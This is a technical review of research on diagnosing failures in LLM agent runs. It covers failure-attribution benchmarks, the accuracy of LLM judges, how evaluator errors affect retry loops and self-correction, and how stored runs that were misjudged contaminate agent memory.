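This kind of measurement needs many extra runs, so most benchmarks rely on human annotators. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from software repair, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks. Annotators looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. In one run, the agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks fixed a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but not the hotel price. The reference label is step 73, where the agent first misrecorded a hotel price, but the hotel it eventually chose appears at step 74. Exact-match scoring would give no credit to a judge that answered 74, although that answer would be just as useful for fixing the problem.

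### Do people agree on the cause?

In LongRCA Bench, 294 of the runs had more than one annotator. Pairs of annotators named the same step 40.3% of the time and steps within five of each other 50.3% of the time. In 38.1% of the pairs, the steps they named were more than 20 apart. The runs averaged 156 steps, so these annotators often chose entirely different parts of the run.

An agreement rate of 40.3% implies that each annotator is right about 63% of the time, not 40%, if every run has one right answer and annotators rarely make the same mistake. Under those assumptions, two annotators agree mainly when both are right, and 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.40. The benchmark's final labels should be more accurate than that, because two experts reviewed the disagreements and the team dropped 60 runs with unresolved problems.

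A failed run may not have a single correct diagnosis. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently check every step of 289 failed multi-agent runs. Of the steps flagged by at least one expert, 16.2% were flagged by all three and 56.1% by only one. The researchers argue that many of these disagreements are reasonable. For example, someone who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame an early decision to write code, while someone who finds writing code acceptable will blame a later step.

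People agree much more on narrower questions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each and had people label every step of an agent's run. Two annotators working independently had a kappa of 0.87 on whether a step made progress towards its subgoal, and 0.94 on whether it completed the subgoal. With the subgoals written down, annotators don't have to decide for themselves what a correct run would look like or trace a final failure back through the steps before it.

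### How accurate are models?

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 natural failures of multi-agent systems. Early language-model judges did little better than chance at finding the faulty step. Later that year, Ge, Xie and colleagues compared 13 methods in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, and the best, their own, found the step in 29.35% of the runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tried five existing methods with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and got accuracies between 30.4% and 36.4%.

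On LongRCA Bench, the same five methods found the decisive error in only 2.8% to 13.2% of runs. These runs are much longer, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive error, but the tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues built a method that summarises sections of the run, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether an earlier instruction already contained the error. It reached 24.1% with the same model and, on a 200-run subset, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 17.0% when given the whole run at once.

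These scores are about half of the 63% calculated above for one annotator. Exact matching makes models look worse than they are, and allowing an error of five steps raises the 24.1% to 37.4%. But most diagnoses are still more than five steps from the reference step.

In and colleagues blame much of the poor record on benchmarks that accept only one answer. They instead asked models to rank suspicious steps, and compared the ranking with how many experts had flagged each step. On their scale, 1 is a perfect ranking, and the top positions count most. On runs that averaged 8 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. On runs that averaged 33 steps, Claude scored 0.44, the best of the six models, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Although models clearly do better than chance, even the best ranking on the longer runs was closer to random than to perfect,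 so single-answer scoring can't fully explain the poor record.

The OSWorld-Pro results show more precisely what is difficult for models. The judge saw a whole run and answered four questions about each step. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, where F1 combines precision and recall. A judge that always answered yes would score no more than 50.

| Question about a step | People | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
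|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |

At maximum reasoning effort, both models were nearly as good as people at recognising a completed subgoal, but much worse at judging progress. Luna, the smallest model in the family, was barely better on progress than always answering yes. Some of these questions are ambiguous, such as whether a step makes progress if it adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. But people agreed with each other too often for ambiguity to explain the whole gap. The results cover just one model family, because other companies' models couldn't handle so many screenshots in one request.

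### Is the agent to blame?

A correct diagnosis also has to separate the agent's mistakes from problems with its environment. In OSWorld-Pro, some subgoals were impossible, for example because a menu option didn't exist. Human annotators marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 5.1%. A judge with this bias will count some impossible subgoals as the agent's mistakes.

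*Verifying the Verifiers* describes judges that decide whether a failure in a software task came from the agent or from a defect in the task. The weaker models had the opposite bias and attributed too many failures to the task. The best one, GPT-5.2 Codex, could run code and tests while it investigated, and reached a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93 between people. This is far better than the results for finding the step where a run went wrong, but the judge chose among a few broad causes instead of more than a hundred steps.

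The evaluator by Rosset and colleagues doesn't lower an agent's process score for obstacles such as login walls, but it does penalise giving up after one attempt. It is also meant to avoid penalising the same mistake repeatedly. If an agent selects the wrong product and then adds it to the cart correctly, the second step shouldn't lose points for the wrong selection.

Judges can also report a decisive error in runs that have none. *Executable Prefix Values* included ten successful runs as decoys, and GPT-6 judges marked a decisive step in eight of them. So when an evaluator wrongly rejects a good run, a judge asked to diagnose it may well invent a mistake.

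Even when a successful run does contain mistakes, a diagnosis can be wrong about which actions were mistakes. *My FAULT* (2026) describes an agent that had to put a hot tomato on a side table. It tried to heat the tomato three times when the action couldn't work, then examined it, found it was cold, and heated it properly. When the model diagnosed its own run, it put about 89% of the penalty on the three useless attempts, but about 10% on the examination, even though that step allowed the run to succeed.

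### Do planted errors give better labels?

Researchers can avoid arguments over the cause of a failure by creating the failure themselves. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) replayed the beginning of a successful run and then injected an error. They kept only the injections that turned a success into a failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause.

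However, planted errors may be too easy to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step on its own. It found the planted error in all 311 runs from one of the benchmark's agent systems, whereas GPT-4.1 found 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2%. The classifier couldn't have detected that a step contradicted an earlier one, so it must have relied on traces left by the injection. In that system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

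Small judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on these labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. A team that trained a judge on these runs could therefore see a high score from a judge that is useless on ordinary failures.

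A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with natural ones. A similar word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. The two kinds of error came largely from different types of task, which may account for some of the difference.

Training on artificial failures can still help a model diagnose natural ones. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on injected errors and on failed runs that the researchers replayed with changes. The model beat much larger models by up to 18% on the natural failures in Who&When, and its feedback improved two multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%.

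### Does a better diagnosis make a better agent?

If a system knew the decisive step, it could restart the agent from just before the mistake. *Executable Prefix Values* estimates that this would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 56%. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower the success rate by 7 points, because some of those runs would have succeeded anyway. The 56% figure is optimistic because it assumes the system never restarts a run that is going to succeed. A judge that finds faults in successful runs would reduce the gain.

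Finding an error and recovering from it are different skills, and an agent can do either without the other. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this by damaging an agent's memory in known ways, then telling the agent only that its answer was wrong. When the damage had removed information, the agent located the problem in 68% of cases but recovered in only 30%. When the damage had distorted information, it located the problem in 57% of cases and recovered in 67%.

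*SREGym* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that repair faulty computer systems. Their success rates were 25 to 46 percentage points lower when their initial diagnosis was wrong, but they still fixed the problem in 22% to 62% of those cases, sometimes by treating a familiar symptom and sometimes by revising the diagnosis as they went. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) found that agents succeeded more often when they changed strategy after a diagnosis than when they changed strategy without one. Neither comparison shows that the diagnosis caused the success, because some problems are easier both to diagnose and to solve.

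### Rewarding advice that works

Another approach is to reward a diagnosis for helping the agent, whether or not it is correct. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic this way. They stopped an agent partway through a task, and the critic wrote 16 alternative pieces of analysis and advice. The agent then continued from the same point with each one. Reinforcement learning made the critic more likely to write the advice that led to success, and left the agent unchanged.

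The critic and the agent were both copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model. The researchers tested the agent with no advice and with advice from the trained critic, an untrained copy of it, or the much larger Kimi K3. The tasks came from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent could ask for advice up to three times.

| Agent and task | No advice | Untrained critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Trained critic |
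|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 21.6% | 23.3% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue with Wikipedia | 10.4% | 16.1% | 19.2% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 23.8% | 20.2% | 30.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 46.6% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 55.9% |
| Kimi K3, MuSiQue with supplied passages | 38.6% | 34.4% | 30.2% | 51.0% |

The Kimi K3 results are the most surprising. Advice from another copy of Kimi K3 lowered its success rate by 8 points, while advice from a trained model a tiny fraction of its size raised it by 12 points. Evidently, a capable model doesn't necessarily give good advice when asked.

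The benefits were less consistent elsewhere. A critic trained on the supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on DeepDive, a web-search benchmark, from 48.8% to 44.5%. Timing also mattered. When Polezhaev and colleagues gave advice at a fixed step, Qwen3-4B succeeded on 17.8% of MuSiQue questions if that was step 3 and 30.9% if it was step 4.

The best advice also seems to depend on which agent receives it. On DeepDive, the smaller agent benefited most from suggestions to search for something specific, because it tended to stop too early, while the larger one benefited most from being told to answer with the evidence it already had. So even a correct diagnosis of a run may not be enough to determine what to tell the agent next.

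This experiment can't show whether accurate diagnoses caused the gains, since nobody scored the critic's analyses for accuracy. The critic might have learned to recognise common weaknesses in the agent, or to do some of the task itself. The researchers acknowledge that on tasks without tools, a critic trained this way could learn to supply the answer.

### Feedback on the quality of the whole run

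Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, tested whether an experience memory works better when it uses more than success or failure. They scored each run with

loss = (1 − y) + (1 − PQ)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and PQ is process quality. PQ starts at 1 and falls if the run is unusually long, contains invalid actions, repeats itself or has an early error. Simple rules calculate all of this, without a judge.

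The system attempts each task with and without lessons from memory. If the runs with a lesson have a lower loss, that lesson becomes more likely to appear in later prompts. The full system beat the strongest existing method, MemRL, by 4.5 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.6 points with Qwen3.5-Flash, averaged over three benchmarks. But it differs from MemRL in several ways, so a test on ALFWorld that changes only the feedback is more informative. For this test, the researchers turned off a feature that shows successful runs to the agent in full.

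| How the memory ranks lessons | DeepSeek, seen tasks | DeepSeek, unseen tasks | Qwen, seen tasks | Qwen, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and process quality | 91.4% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Outcome only | 78.8% | 79.4% | 76.9% | 82.3% |
| Similarity to the task only | 84.8% | 83.1% | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| No memory | 68.6% | 74.9% | 65.0% | 70.4% |

Adding process quality improved the success rate by 4 to 13 points over outcome-only feedback. With DeepSeek, however, ranking lessons by outcome was worse than ranking them by similarity alone, which ignores their past results. Compared with that similarity ranking, the advantage of process quality for DeepSeek shrinks to about 7 points. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek succeeded so often that success was weak evidence of which lessons had helped.

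These results support more detailed feedback, but process quality (PQ) provides much less information than a diagnosis. If the shopping agent took a short, tidy route to the wrong purchase date, its PQ would be a perfect 1. The score contains no information about the Recent Orders table or the unopened order history. The outcomes in this experiment also came from the benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of wrong feedback.

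### Testing right and wrong diagnoses directly

A direct test of whether a correct diagnosis helps would give the same agent a correct diagnosis after some failures and a wrong one after others. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) uses this kind of design for agents that act by writing programs. A fixed series of checks gives each failure one of 14 labels, and a lookup table turns the label into a diagnosis with instructions on what to do and avoid. The experiment compares retries that use this feedback with retries that use mismatched feedback or the same fixed guidance every time. Comparing matched with mismatched feedback separates the benefit of the right diagnosis from that of having another attempt.

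Even this design leaves out the kind of mistake a language-model judge is likely to make. An agent may find it easy to ignore feedback about a failure that plainly didn't happen, but a judge's wrong diagnosis is usually plausible. For example, the judge might identify a failing test as the mistake when the real mistake was an earlier search. To measure the harm from such errors, researchers would need to give agents plausible but wrong diagnoses of runs whose decisive steps they had already measured.

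## What does a wrong verdict cost when an agent tries again?

When an agent can retry a task, a false positive makes it stop with a wrong answer. A false negative makes it try again, and it may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the attempts are independent, the share of tasks that end correctly can't rise above the evaluator's precision, however many attempts the agent gets. Real agents differ from this simple model, and which error hurts them more depends largely on whether they can keep a right answer once they have one.

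### How does the retry loop work?

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had a language model write a reflection on each rejected run, then added it to the agent's prompt for the next attempt. The agent usually kept only its last one to three reflections.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up a mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. In its reflection, the agent wrote that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its next attempt succeeded.

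The quality of the verdicts varied a lot between experiments. ALFWorld signals when a task is complete, so the evaluator only had to detect runs that were stuck. A simple rule flagged repeated actions and runs of more than 30 steps, and the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. The agent never saw the correct answer, but the verdicts indicated when it should stop trying.

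The programming experiments are a better guide to imperfect evaluators. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. The agent wrote up to six tests of its own for each problem and submitted its program once they all passed.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Reflexion | Accepted programs that were wrong | Rejected programs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
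| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

Shinn and colleagues report that 1.4% of accepted programs were wrong for HumanEval in Python and 16.3% for MBPP. They call this share the false-positive rate, but it is 1 minus precision. They blame the poor MBPP result on the difference between the two rates. That difference can explain why Reflexion gained so little, but not why it scored below a single attempt, because a false positive on the first attempt leaves the agent with the program it would have submitted anyway. Unless the three-point drop is noise, it must come from right programs that the tests rejected and the agent then broke. Most of the programs that the MBPP tests rejected were right, so the agent had many chances to break one.

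Removing the tests altogether also seems to hurt the agent's results. On the 50 hardest Rust problems, an agent that reflected without running tests solved 52%, compared with 60% for a single attempt, a difference of only four problems. Without test results, the agent had no signal to stop, so it kept editing programs that already worked.

### How high can retries raise the success rate?

The limit follows from the formula for precision. As before, let p be the agent's success rate on one attempt, t the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepts, and f the false-positive rate. The evaluator accepts any given attempt with probability

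A = p·t + (1 − p)·f

For the agent to stop at attempt k with a right answer, the evaluator must reject k − 1 attempts and then accept a successful one. This has probability (1 − A)^(k − 1) · p·t. Adding this up over every k gives

p·t / A = precision

With p = 0.3, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the limit is 63%. Reducing f to 0.05 raises it to 87%. If the agent has only n attempts and returns the last one when the evaluator accepts none, the share of right answers is

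[1 − (1 − A)^n] · precision + (1 − A)^(n − 1) · p·(1 − t)

The last term covers right answers that the evaluator rejected but the agent returned anyway.

| Attempts allowed | f = 0.2 | f = 0.05 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 57% | 66% |
| 5 | 58% | 71% | 83% |
| 10 | 63% | 84% | 97% |
| No limit | 63% | 87% | 100% |

So even a fairly bad evaluator nearly doubles the success rate within five attempts, but further attempts add almost nothing. An evaluator with J = 0 wouldn't help, because its precision would equal p.

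False negatives also lower the limit when f is above 0, because each rejected right answer leads to another attempt, which may produce a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts. If f were 0, a false negative would only waste an attempt. Lowering t from 0.8 to 0.5 in the first example reduces the limit from 63% to 52%.

The best evaluator can therefore depend on how many attempts the agent gets. Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge accepted far more successful web runs than the benchmarks' rules did, but also more failed ones. Using the error rates of both evaluators and an agent that succeeds on 27% of attempts, the formula gives 50% for the judge and 46% for the rules after three attempts, and 68% and 74% after ten.

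### What if some tasks are harder than others?

The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice, the agent solves the easy tasks quickly and spends its later attempts on hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with programming problems. Models generated up to hundreds of solutions per problem. HumanEval's own tests were the evaluator, and a much larger set of tests provided the ground truth. One wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted them to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

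For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the problems are described as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept all right programs and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that an accepted program is right 84% of the time on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. With no limit on attempts, 72% of problems end with a right program, compared with the 84% that a team would expect if it had measured precision on first attempts.

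It can therefore be best to give up early. Stroebl and colleagues gave the agent one point for a right program and subtracted points for a wrong one. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation was free. They also found that weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests. Some of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried. The models are old and the problems are short, but the same arithmetic applies to current agents on tasks that are hard for them.

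### Do recurring errors do more harm than random ones?

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator's errors are random. Its false positives could instead be systematic. If it accepts every wrong answer on 20% of tasks and none on the others, the overall false-positive rate is still 0.2, but the limit rises from 63% to 85% with the same p and t. The limit is higher because the agent can keep trying on 80% of tasks without any risk of stopping at a wrong answer, whereas random errors create that risk on every attempt at every task.

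The opposite is true for false negatives. If the evaluator rejects every right answer on 20% of tasks and accepts every right answer on the rest, the limit falls from 63% to 55%. On the affected tasks, the agent keeps trying until the evaluator accepts a wrong answer. The rule that accepted only the bare words "Acadia National Park" would have this effect on an agent that always answers in full sentences.

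Attempts by real agents aren't independent either. A useful reflection raises the chance of success on the next attempt, but an agent may also repeat its mistake. In Shinn and colleagues' HotpotQA experiments, agents that retried without reflections never solved a question they had failed the first time. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the researchers stopped after four trials because the reflections weren't helping. A retry may also start from a different state. Benchmarks can reset a website between attempts, but an agent that buys the wrong cereal on a real site can't simply start again.

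### Web agents with imperfect judges

Pan and colleagues tested the retry loop on WebArena with several versions of their evaluator. The three main versions agreed with the ground truth on 74% to 82% of WebArena runs and 90% to 93% of Android runs. The agent succeeded on about 14% of WebArena tasks, so rejecting every run would have been about 86% accurate there, higher than any of the three.

Even so, the evaluators helped. Without retries, the agent succeeded on 15.6% of tasks. Up to three rounds of Reflexion raised this to about 18% with the cheapest of the three evaluators (74.4% accurate), a relative gain of 16%, and to about 20% with GPT-4V (80.6% accurate), a relative gain of 29%. The researchers also ran the loop with WebArena's own checks as the oracle, to get an upper bound. The same checks scored the final results, so this is an upper bound on the benchmark score but not necessarily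 on real success, since Lù and colleagues later found that the checks reject many good runs.

Pan and colleagues report from a preliminary study that false negatives did more harm than false positives. When the evaluator rejected a successful run, the retry nearly always failed. Shinn and colleagues preferred false negatives to false positives for their programming agent, because the agent might notice that a test was wrong and leave the program alone.

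The two views are compatible if the agents differ in how easily they can keep a right answer. A programming agent has its old program in the prompt and can submit it again unchanged. A web agent has to repeat a long series of actions, and its reflection contains instructions to do something different.

The agent's low success rate matters too. The GPT-4V loop rescued, on balance, about one failed run in 20. A false positive therefore lost perhaps a 5% chance of a rescue (slightly more in reality, because lost successes cancelled out some of the rescues), while a false negative lost nearly a whole success. Failed runs outnumbered successful ones by about five to one, but at equal error rates false negatives would still do more harm overall. False positives could easily do more harm with an agent that usually fixes its mistakes on the second try.

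### Fine-tuning on accepted steps

To test filtered behaviour cloning on phone agents, Pan and colleagues compared it with training on everything the agent did.

| Agent | No training | Trained on all steps | Trained on accepted steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogAgent, iOS (52 test tasks) | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Auto-UI, Android (96 test tasks) | 15 | 18.9 | 26.0 |

The Android result is the stronger evidence because it averages three training runs with similar results. About two thirds of the improvement there comes from filtering, and the rest from simply training on more of the agent's own behaviour. People who checked 50 of the evaluator's verdicts on iOS steps agreed with 43.

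An evaluator that is wrong on about one step in seven can therefore still select useful training data. But Pan and colleagues didn't train an agent on perfectly filtered steps, so their results don't show how much the mistakes hurt training. False negatives should do less harm here than in a retry loop, because rejecting a good step only removes one training example.

### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

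The easiest evaluator to set up is the agent's own model, asked to check its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a loop in which an oracle stopped the model as soon as it was right. It used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds of self-correction | Self-correction with an oracle |
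|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

The oracle makes the loop look much better than it is. It prevents the model from changing right answers, so the score can't fall, and on multiple-choice questions even random guessing would raise it. Without the oracle, GPT-3.5 changed right mathematics answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. On CommonSenseQA, asking the model to find problems seems to have pushed it towards other plausible options.

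Some apparent gains from self-correction also come from describing the task better. In an earlier experiment, models had to write a text using a long list of concepts, and self-correction raised coverage from 44% to 67%. But the original prompt hadn't clearly asked for all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and self-correction lowered coverage to 75.1%.

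These models are now very old, and later reasoning models do check their own work. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares ordinary models with reasoning models such as Qwen3. Both kinds corrected themselves after an obvious contradiction or failed check, but only the reasoning models regularly went back to question a step when nothing had visibly gone wrong. The comparison counts only cases where a model left a wrong path and reached the right answer, so it can't show how often questioning steps in this way turns a right answer into a wrong one.

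A better model also doesn't necessarily fix a larger share of its own mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper's suggested explanation is that the stronger model's errors are deeper and so harder to correct. If so, self-correction would stay limited even as models improve, because their first answers would contain fewer easy mistakes.

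*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) tests what another review adds once a reasoning model has already checked its work. It also summarizes earlier work that distinguishes keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones. An agent with an unreliable evaluator needs to do both to gain from retries.

### Is it better to choose among several attempts?

An agent could avoid overwriting right answers by making several separate attempts and choosing one at the end. If a judge picks the first attempt it accepts, the limit is the same as for independent retries. But because all the attempts are available, the system can also compare them.

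The simplest comparison is a majority vote. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with a vote among three, 85.3% among six and 88.2% among nine. A debate, in which copies of the model criticised each other's answers, was less accurate than a vote among the same number of answers, reaching 83.2% with six and 83.0% with nine.

Voting needs no evaluator, but it only works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If the agent read the Recent Orders table in most of its attempts at the purchase-date task, voting would select the wrong date. Voting is also hard to apply to tasks without a short final answer, such as repairing a program or changing a website.

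### How much does the feedback need to contain?

An agent can use a verdict to decide whether to retry, but not what to change. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much it helps to give the agent more informative feedback. The paper compares two metrics. Seq@K is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure, and Pass@K is the share it solves in at least one of K independent attempts. The benchmark's grader decides what counts as solved in both cases, so the agent never stops at an answer that the grader would fail.

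The table shows results with five attempts on HumanEval Pro, a harder version of HumanEval.

| Model | Independent attempts | Told only that it failed | Shown failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0% | 33.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2% | 37.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

A correct verdict alone helped Sonnet a great deal, presumably because Sonnet could work out why its program had failed, but it barely helped DeepSeek and Qwen. Seeing the failed tests helped every model, but this feedback included the expected outputs of up to two tests the grader used. An agent learning from new tasks wouldn't normally have those outputs.

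On CLBench DKR, whose graders check answers against lists of requirements, a critic's usefulness depended on whether it had the list. When five models made fresh, independent attempts, they fixed 36.5% of the requirements they had first failed. They fixed 34.4% when told only that they had failed, 36.8% when given criticism from a model without the list, and 73.8% when given criticism from a model with it. An ordinary judge most resembles the critic without the list, so it may correctly reject a run and still write a detailed critique that helps no more than starting again.

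Agents can also fail to use good feedback. Claude Opus 5.5 annotated 842 revisions and found that 44% addressed all the feedback, 34% some and 22% none. On the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised programs were identical to the previous attempt. Other revisions fixed one requirement and broke another. Over four attempts at a podcast review, GPT-5.2 reduced the number of failed requirements from four to one. On its fifth, it fixed the last problem but failed a requirement it had just satisfied.

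How an agent remembers earlier attempts also matters. Replacing them with a summary lowered success by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but made little difference on programming tasks. Reflexion's short written reflections may lose useful information in the same way.

Yen and colleagues came across some wrong verdicts in their benchmarks. In 15 of 100 programming tasks, the tests called a function whose name the task never gave, so a program with the right logic would fail unless it used that name. They left these tasks out of the comparison above. One of them was to check whether any of several bank balances fell below zero. After seeing a failed test, Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function, kept the logic and passed. Qwen3 Coder Flash identified the mismatch on its fourth attempt and described it as a copy-paste error in the task, but kept the old name and failed all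 five times. An agent told only that its program had failed would have had good reason to rewrite logic that was already correct.

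## What happens when misjudged runs are stored and reused?

A failed run stored as a success can affect every later task in which an agent retrieves it. Agents tend to imitate the runs they retrieve, so an old mistake can produce new failures, and the system stores those as well if the evaluator accepts them. In the fullest experiment on this problem, two of three agents did worse when they stored every run than when they never added to their memory. Accurate verdicts fixed much of this, but many harmful memories come from runs that the evaluator judged correctly.

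### How one wrong verdict spreads

Suppose the judge accepts the shopping agent's wrong answer from the Recent Orders table, and the system stores the run as a good example. Another customer then asks how much they have spent on the site in total. This request resembles the first, so the system retrieves the stored run and puts it in the agent's prompt. The agent copies the approach, adds up the recent orders and gives a total that is too low. The page seems to support the total, so the judge accepts this run too. The memory now contains two examples of reading the wrong table, and the system may retrieve both for the next request about past orders.

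A simple model shows how far this can go. Suppose the agent retrieves one past run for each task. It succeeds 60% of the time if that run was a real success and 20% of the time if it was a failure. If c is the contamination of the memory, the agent's success rate is

p = 0.6·(1 − c) + 0.2·c

The evaluator then decides which of the new runs to store. As before, t is the share of successful runs it accepts and f is its false-positive rate, so the contamination of the new entries is

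(1 − p)·f / [(1 − p)·f + p·t]

The failures in the first batch lower the agent's success rate, which raises the contamination of the next batch. This repeats until both level off.

| Evaluator | Contamination of first batch | Contamination in the long run | Success rate in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| t = 0.8, f = 0.2 | 14% | 18% | 53% |
| t = 0.8, f = 0.5 | 29% | 47% | 41% |
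| Accepts everything | 40% | 67% | 33% |

So the errors compound but level off. If the agent succeeded on 40% of tasks without a memory, the evaluator with f = 0.5 would make the memory almost worthless, and storing every run would make it harmful.

The model assumes that errors are random. Systematic errors would do more harm on some kinds of task than others, because the agent retrieves runs from similar tasks. For example, it could retrieve mostly bad examples for requests about past orders, even if the rest of the memory contains fairly few.

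Some systems also store a score with each run and retrieve high-scoring runs more often. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) analysed a system in which the chance of retrieving a run is proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its score and T controls how much scores matter. Suppose a fifth of the stored runs are wrong and T is 0.5. If right runs score 1 and wrong runs score 0, the wrong ones make up about 3% of retrievals. If the agent grades its own runs and gives them all a 1, the wrong ones make up 20%. Even when scores don't affect retrieval, the agent may trust a run more because its prompt shows a high score beside it.

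### Three agents and four storage rules

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested what happens when three agents build up a memory over more than a thousand tasks. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and succeeds if the path stays close enough to a reference path. The CIC-IoT agent identifies types of network attack from internet traffic data. All three used GPT-4o mini in the main experiments. They started with 100 or 180 examples in memory and retrieved the one to four most similar records from it for each task.

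The researchers compared four rules for adding runs to the memory. The first kept the memory fixed at the initial examples, the second stored every run, the third stored the runs that a language model accepted, and the fourth stored the runs that matched the ground truth.

| Storage rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
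| Store what a language model accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Store what matches the ground truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worst when they stored every run and best when they stored only real successes. The first three CIC-IoT results are too close to separate, differing by at most eight tasks out of 1,200. Over time, AgentDriver kept improving when it stored only real successes, whereas agents that stored every run did not improve or got worse.

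The language-model evaluator gave mixed results. For EHRAgent, it barely evaluated anything, because the system stored every run that the agent itself declared finished. By the end, the memory had gained 1,781 runs, but the agent had answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the new entries must have been failures. Accuracy was still nearly double that of the fixed memory. AgentDriver used a separate judging prompt, and by the same calculation at least 24% of its new entries were failures. Its success rate fell below that of the fixed memory, even though it had stored a far smaller share of failures than EHRAgent.

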